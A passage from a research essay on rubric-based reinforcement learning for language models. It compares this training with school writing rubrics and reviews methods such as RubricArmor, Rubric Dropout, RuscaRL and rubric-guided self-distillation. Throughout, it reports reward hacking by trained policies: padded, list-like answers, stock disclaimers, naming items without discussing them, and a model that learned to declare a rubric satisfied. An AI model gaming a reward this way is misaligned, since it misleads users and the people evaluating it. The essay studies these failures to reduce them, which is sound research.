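The new policy $\pi$ multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1 is about 148 times the factor for one with a reward of 0.5. Mistakes in ranking the best answers therefore matter far more than mistakes in ranking the worst. Many rubrics can't rank the best answers, because several good answers meet every criterion and tie.

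To break such ties, they showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers to a prompt and had it turn the differences between them into new criteria. Criteria from a pair of merely good answers left the HealthBench score at 29.1, no better than with the original rubrics. Raising the score to 35.1 required four varied pairs of excellent answers.

Finer criteria can still favor longer answers. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this method, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 27.7% to 40.0%. The length-corrected win rate rose from 28.9% to 31.9%, about a quarter as much.

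In their own method, RubricArmor, one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as a reply that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A second model confirms that the flaw is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 71.7% when the first model only described possible flaws instead of writing a bad answer. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Training with RubricArmor gave about the same uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate as training with the finer criteria, but a higher length-corrected rate of 33.6%.

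AMARIS revises the rubric in response to what the policy actually does, so it isn't limited to flaws that an attacker comes up with. After each training step, language models read the policy's answers, look for signs of reward hacking and store their notes. Another model uses the notes to revise the rubric, either to discourage a bad habit or to raise a standard the policy already meets. This uses about 2.7 million tokens per step but adds only around 5% to the training time, because it mostly runs in the background.

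The results give little support to the idea that a rubric is harder to exploit if it keeps changing during training. Wu and colleagues took the final version of an evolving rubric shared by all prompts, froze it and trained a new model on it from scratch. On HealthBench, the frozen rubric did as well as the evolving one. On WritingBench, the score was 57.1 with the initial rubric, 59.9 with the frozen final one and 60.3 with the evolving one. Most of the benefit came from better criteria, so a developer might be able to evolve a rubric once and reuse it, although Wu and colleagues warn that it may suit other models less well.

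Rubric Dropout changes the target without improving the criteria. At each step, it scores all answers to the same prompt on the same random selection of criteria. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this changes only the scale of each answer's average advantage. It also adds noise, most of all for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They hope this will make shortcuts harder to learn than broad improvements.

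Dropout seems to slow the damage more than prevent it. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, a stronger judge's score for the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the peak with half the criteria ignored was 31.5. In science, the ordinary model fell 21.5 points from its peak and the dropout model fell 16.4. Stopping training at the right time would have brought most of the same benefit, if the developer could identify that time. The medical gains are also uncertain. For the 4-billion-parameter model, dropout raised the score from 23.2 to 26.2 in one run, but a second run scored 23.1.

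Even so, the answers from late in training are among the clearest examples of formulaic writing in rubric-trained models. Yang and colleagues describe the ordinary model's answers as mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science all of them reached the length limit. The dropout models' output stayed more varied, with an average entropy of 0.347 in science, compared with 0.295 for the ordinary model.

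One of the medical rubrics they print suggests where such habits might come from. The question is about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury, and a sentence or two would answer it. The rubric includes a criterion for brevity, but it also requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", two synonyms for the injury at least twice each, a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors and a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". A policy can't earn full marks on this rubric without writing to a formula, however the points are added. Conjunctive aggregation could make things worse by withholding credit for a correct age range until the answer also has the titled section. Under dropout, the section still earns reward whenever its criterion is kept. A developer would have to delete those criteria to get a plain answer to the parent's question.

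## Where the comparison with student writers holds and where it fails

A student given the rubric on nursemaid's elbow would know to add a section titled "Upper Age Limit", but a policy in ordinary rubric training is never shown that requirement. Training can reinforce the section only after the policy happens to write one, and the title will earn no reward on the next question. The policy may still learn to divide its answers into titled sections, but from rewards rather than from reading the rubric. Some parts of this comparison are supported by evidence about both students and models, while others rest on reasoning alone.

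### How both earn points

Scores for both students and models measure something narrower than good writing. Texas officials gave high marks to thin arguments, and language models judging without a rubric often chose medical answers written before training over those written after. The effect of scoring on the writer is much better documented for models, because researchers could compare their answers from before and after training.

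Students and models probably both learn the easiest rewarded features first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports some evidence of this for models. The researchers sorted medical criteria into groups, and in every run the trained models were more likely to satisfy a whole group if the untrained model had missed only one criterion in it than if it had missed two or more. The school studies didn't track what students learned first, so for students this remains a plausible assumption.

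Adding up separate scores lets a writer offset a serious weakness with easy points. Experiments that regrouped criteria support this for models, but the argument for students rests mostly on arithmetic. Students can only offset a weakness if their scores differ across criteria. Under Western Australia's old rubric, most pupils' scores hardly differed, so few could have made up for weak ideas with excellent punctuation.

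Finally, a hurried grader may give credit for merely mentioning a topic. Commercial scorers in Hillocks' account spent about a minute on each essay, and weak model judges credited criteria that an answer only partly met. But the edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that the mention has to be specific to earn credit. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the medical reward, while naming only the general topic changed it by −0.4 points out of 100, within the noise. For the baby with a fever, the word "meningitis" might earn points where a remark about serious causes would not. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to name specific items without discussing them more than it would learn to be vague.

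### What different rubrics have in common

A school rubric usually applies to every essay of a certain kind, so a student can prepare one structure and reuse it. Many training rubrics are instance-specific, which should make this harder. Here are three invented rubrics of four equally weighted criteria:

| Drooping basil | Dripping tap | Sore knee after running |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions dry soil | Mentions a worn washer | Mentions a sudden increase in distance |
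| Mentions watering until the pot drains | Mentions turning off the water first | Mentions a few days of rest |
| Lists at least three possible causes | Lists at least three possible causes | Lists at least three possible causes |
| Suggests an expert if the problem continues | Suggests an expert if the problem continues | Suggests an expert if the problem continues |

A policy that learns to mention the worn washer earns a quarter of the reward on one prompt and nothing on the other two. If it learns to list three causes and suggest an expert, it earns half of the reward on all three prompts. Over thousands of prompts, training reinforces the behaviors that shared criteria reward far more often than any behavior specific to one prompt.

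Even without the last two rows, the rubrics would still share a pattern, because the remaining six criteria each reward mentioning something, though they have no subject in common. A policy that can't predict which facts a rubric contains can still raise its average reward by including more facts. This may be how instance-specific rubrics produce long, list-like answers even though no criterion requires length.

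Real rubrics overlap in both ways. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for the question "What disease is caused by a long-term lack of vitamin B1?" The answer is one word, beriberi, but the rubric has 23 criteria. The six with the most weight include a disclaimer telling the reader to seek immediate medical attention and at least four bulleted symptoms for each of two types of the disease. Like the nursemaid's elbow rubric, it rewards a list that the question didn't require.

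Some developers try to remove the overlap. In *APTER* (2026), a model audits the criteria for each prompt and, as instructed, deletes "generic filler". But general criteria are hard to avoid even when experts write the rubrics. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, experts wrote criteria for each prompt separately, yet many fell into categories that both fields shared, such as practical usefulness and the handling of uncertainty. Shared criteria can also help. The Health-SCORE project reused a criterion against verbosity across many prompts, and its model's answers became shorter.

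Indirect evidence suggests that models learn what rubrics have in common. Disclaimers, which suit almost any medical question, spread more than any other category of content in Mahmoud and colleagues' answers. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts alone, using a form of rubric training called RuscaRL. Its score on WritingBench rose from 45.2 to 55.8, close to the 56.1 it reached when they trained it on writing prompts. Medical rubrics don't contain instructions for reports or speeches, so the model must have learned something general. It may have learned to cover more of a request, or only to write in a way that the judge scores highly. But the medical training lowered its score on Creative Writing v3, a test of stories, from 37.4 to 35.1.

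### Handing the model the rubric

Putting a rubric in a model's prompt is the closest equivalent to handing one to a student. Rezaei and colleagues did this with four small models. On medical prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 33% of the rubric when it was left out of the prompt and 78% when it was included. The four models gained 43 to 46 points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's medical score by only 10.4 points, although that test used different prompts and a stricter judge.

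Models that reason in writing before they answer also treated the rubric much as an anxious student might. Rezaei and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking a rubric with 30 criteria on a thyroid disorder that causes attacks of muscle weakness. They told it to address the criteria naturally, without referring to them, but its reasoning went through every criterion by number ("That covers criterion 1") and included reminders to use exact phrases such as "rebound hyperkalemia". Explicit references to the rubric appeared in 70% of this model's reasoning on 4,000 medical prompts and in 73% for a larger version, compared with less than 1% for each model without the rubric.

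Rubric-guided self-distillation turns this advantage into training. It uses two copies of one model. The student copy sees only the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher copy, whose weights stay fixed, sees the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer up to each token. Training moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's by minimizing

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\bigl(\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,R,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

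Here $q$ is the prompt, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the answer before token $t$, and $T$ the full answer's length. $D$ measures how far the student's distribution $\pi_S$ is from the teacher's, $\pi_T$. No judge scores anything during training. For the reasoning models, the researchers left the reasoning out of the loss so that the student wouldn't learn to cite criteria it couldn't see.

On new prompts without a rubric, the students gained an average of 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science, only about 20% and 11% of what the models gained from seeing the rubric. One would expect this if most of a rubric's value is specific to its prompt, because knowing that one answer should mention rebound hyperkalemia doesn't help with a question about beriberi.

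Over two tests in each field, self-distillation improved rubric scores about as much as ordinary rubric training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. But with the two Qwen2.5 models, ordinary training produced answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as long by the end. Rezaei and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 extract and check the factual claims in answers to 300 HealthBench prompts:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Claims per answer | Share false |
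|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After ordinary rubric training | 38.4 | 45.1% |

Critics of school rubrics worry that students who see the criteria will write to them mechanically. In this experiment, the model that learned from a copy of itself given the rubric padded its answers less than the model that learned from scores alone. The weak judge probably explains part of the difference, though training on scores alone still gave longer answers with a stronger judge. For the two reasoning models, the difference in length was smaller, and in science it was reversed, with training on scores alone shortening the answers.

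### Taking the rubric away again

RuscaRL (Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning) shows the policy the rubric early in training and then withdraws it. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the idea from educational psychology, where scaffolding means supporting a learner and reducing the support as the learner improves. Panadero and Jonsson similarly suggest removing parts of a rubric over the school year.

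The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and sees a different share of the rubric for each one. At a point $t$ in training, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, the share for answer $i$ is

$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{G-i}{G-1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}$$

With eight answers and a rubric of 14 criteria, the policy at first receives 14 criteria for one answer, 12 for the next, and so on down to none. The second factor phases out these criteria around the point $t_0$, at a speed set by $\alpha$. With the usual settings ($\alpha=125$ and $t_0=0.2$) in a run of 500 steps, this factor falls from 92% at step 90 to 8% at step 110. A judge scores every answer on the full rubric. The update then makes the best answers more likely given the prompt alone, so the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

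Zhou and colleagues compared this with ordinary rubric training and with keeping the full rubric in view throughout. They trained separately for medicine and writing, and tested all the models without rubrics:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HealthBench | WritingBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 45.2 | 37.4 |
| Ordinary rubric training | 52.0 | 53.7 | 38.8 |
| Full rubric always in view | 36.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 |
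| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 56.1 | 38.6 |

The model that always had the rubric learned much less, probably because it came to depend on the rubric, which it didn't have during the tests. None of the methods improved stories much.

Zhou and colleagues also sampled 16 answers to each medical prompt during training and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. Variety fell quickly under ordinary rubric training, especially in meaning, while under RuscaRL it rose at first and then declined slowly. This is direct evidence that ordinary rubric training can make a model's answers less varied, though only for one model and one subject.

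They also describe RuscaRL's answers as more novel. For 321 test answers, the trained model assigned each token, on average, more than twice the probability that the original model did. Only 45 answers from ordinary training passed that threshold. But newly learned boilerplate would pass it too, so the measure can't distinguish an original idea from a new formula.

### Conflicting results on stories

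Two later comparisons disagree about what RuscaRL does to creative writing. Hou and colleagues, who developed RISE-RL, found that it lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score on Creative Writing v3 from 64.9 to 42.8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which introduced ProRubric, reports that it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 27.9 to 34.0. Both trained Qwen3 models on writing prompts from RubricHub, but much else was different:

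| | RISE-RL comparison | ProRubric comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model | 40.3 → 38.7 | 27.9 → 34.0 |
| Larger model | 64.9 → 42.8 (14B) | 36.0 → 38.6 (8B) |
| Training steps | 500 | 250 |
| Penalty for drifting | Small | None |
| Penalty for very long answers | None listed | Yes |
| Judge during training | GPT-OSS-120B | Doubao-mini |
| Training runs per model | One | Three |

Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, because the 4B model also got slightly worse in one comparison and better in the other.

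The same untrained 4B model scored 40.3 in Hou and colleagues' evaluation and 27.9 in the other, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of the benchmark's usual judge. Training the model to imitate released answers also had opposite effects in the two evaluations. Both groups used nearly the same 26,000 answers, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, but the model's creative-writing score fell from 40.3 to 33.0 in Hou and colleagues' evaluation and rose from 27.9 to 35.5 in the other. Since the effects of two unrelated methods reversed, the way the stories were judged is a likely reason.

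However, a difference in judging doesn't explain the 22-point drop, because ordinary rubric training left the 14B model's score unchanged at 64.9 in the same evaluation. Hou and colleagues suspect that withdrawing the rubric caused the drop. In two RuscaRL runs they examined, the reward collapsed around step 100, when the model lost access to the rubric, and never returned to its earlier level. Some of that collapse was inevitable, since a model scores far higher when it can see the rubric. Neither run was the 14B writing run that had the 22-point drop. One of them also trained a 14B model, but on chat, and its win rate on Arena-Hard still rose from 21.1% to 46.0%, so a collapse in reward doesn't have to ruin the finished model.

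The training settings may have contributed. RuscaRL had a penalty for drifting and no listed penalty for long answers, while ordinary rubric training had the reverse. Hou and colleagues also sampled RuscaRL's training answers with low randomness. Zhou and colleagues had used the same sampling for most models but abandoned it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because its output entropy quickly collapsed.

Zhou and colleagues' results fall between the two. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.5 to 54.2 on the same benchmark, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 74.4 to 74.3. Showing a model the rubric and then removing it may damage its stories under some conditions, but one bad run is weak evidence that it usually does. Having both groups' judges score the same stories would show how much of the conflict comes from evaluation.

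Self-distillation has also had one poor result on writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a version of it lowered the 8B model's creative-writing score from 36.0 to 23.2 and left the 4B model's unchanged. The score may have dropped because the researchers limited its training answers to 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the limit for RuscaRL.

### Teachers, practice and other readers

Students often learned the five-paragraph theme from a teacher, but ordinary rubric training has no teacher to supply a template. The policy can only make more use of structures that already appear in its own answers, so its formula depends heavily on earlier training. Imitation is the closest equivalent to a teacher with a template, and it is probably how the copying model in *OPD Before RL* learned to declare the rubric satisfied.

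A model also gets far more practice than a student. In Rezaei and colleagues' medical runs, ordinary training scored 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts in each of five passes, or about a million answers in total. The eighth graders in the experiment on instructional rubrics wrote three essays. If a trick appears by chance once in 10,000 answers, the model will produce it about a hundred times, and training can reinforce it each time. A student would almost certainly never find it by chance, but could quickly learn it from a classmate. This comparison is an inference from the numbers, but it fits well with CHERRL, where useless features spread through answers, some of them only after hundreds of steps.

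Students have other readers besides the grader, and other reasons to write. A student may want to impress a friend, or may dislike a dull sentence enough to change it even if that loses a point. During rubric training, a reader's boredom affects the model only if a criterion or another part of the reward accounts for it. A penalty for drifting from the original model can preserve some earlier habits, but it also limits what the model learns. No study has measured how much students' other motives keep them from writing to the rubric.

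High stakes have no good counterpart in rubric-based reinforcement learning. Panadero and Jonsson blame teaching to the test on the test's stakes, which a school can lower. Under GRPO, multiplying or dividing every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, so a developer who wants to reduce the pressure has to train for fewer steps, take smaller steps or add another term to the objective.

Developers have one advantage over schools because they can change a rubric during training, whereas the flawed school rubric in Western Australia lasted at least five years. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers as the model learns and adds criteria based on the differences. One new criterion was that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which targets the inventory habit. But revision can also add to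 the problem. The same method produced general criteria about structure, and if such criteria recur across prompts, following them can become a habit.

### What the comparison predicts

The school experience gives no reason to expect models to settle on the five-paragraph theme or any other particular template, because teachers chose that one. It also doesn't imply that hiding the rubric would help. The models being trained don't normally see the rubric, and many of them pad their answers anyway.

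Complaints about sameness in student essays are especially hard to apply to models. A teacher who reads thirty similar essays is comparing thirty writers, but thirty answers from one model are more like thirty essays by one student, which would probably resemble each other too. A fair test of a model's variety would compare its answers with many pieces by one author, or compare the model's answers before and after training.

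The comparison with student writers does support predictions that depend only on which behavior earns points. When rubrics give points for mentioning things and deduct little for excess, answers should include more and more material. A better judge should award fewer undeserved points, but the incentive to add material should remain. The medical experiments support both predictions, although the results on writing tasks show that longer answers aren't always worse.

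A more specific prediction is that a model will apply criteria shared by many rubrics even where no rubric calls for them. For example, a model trained on medical rubrics that often reward a disclaimer about seeing a professional should start recommending experts in answers about houseplants. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same medical prompts, deleting the disclaimer criteria for one of them, and comparing how often each recommends an expert when asked about houseplants.
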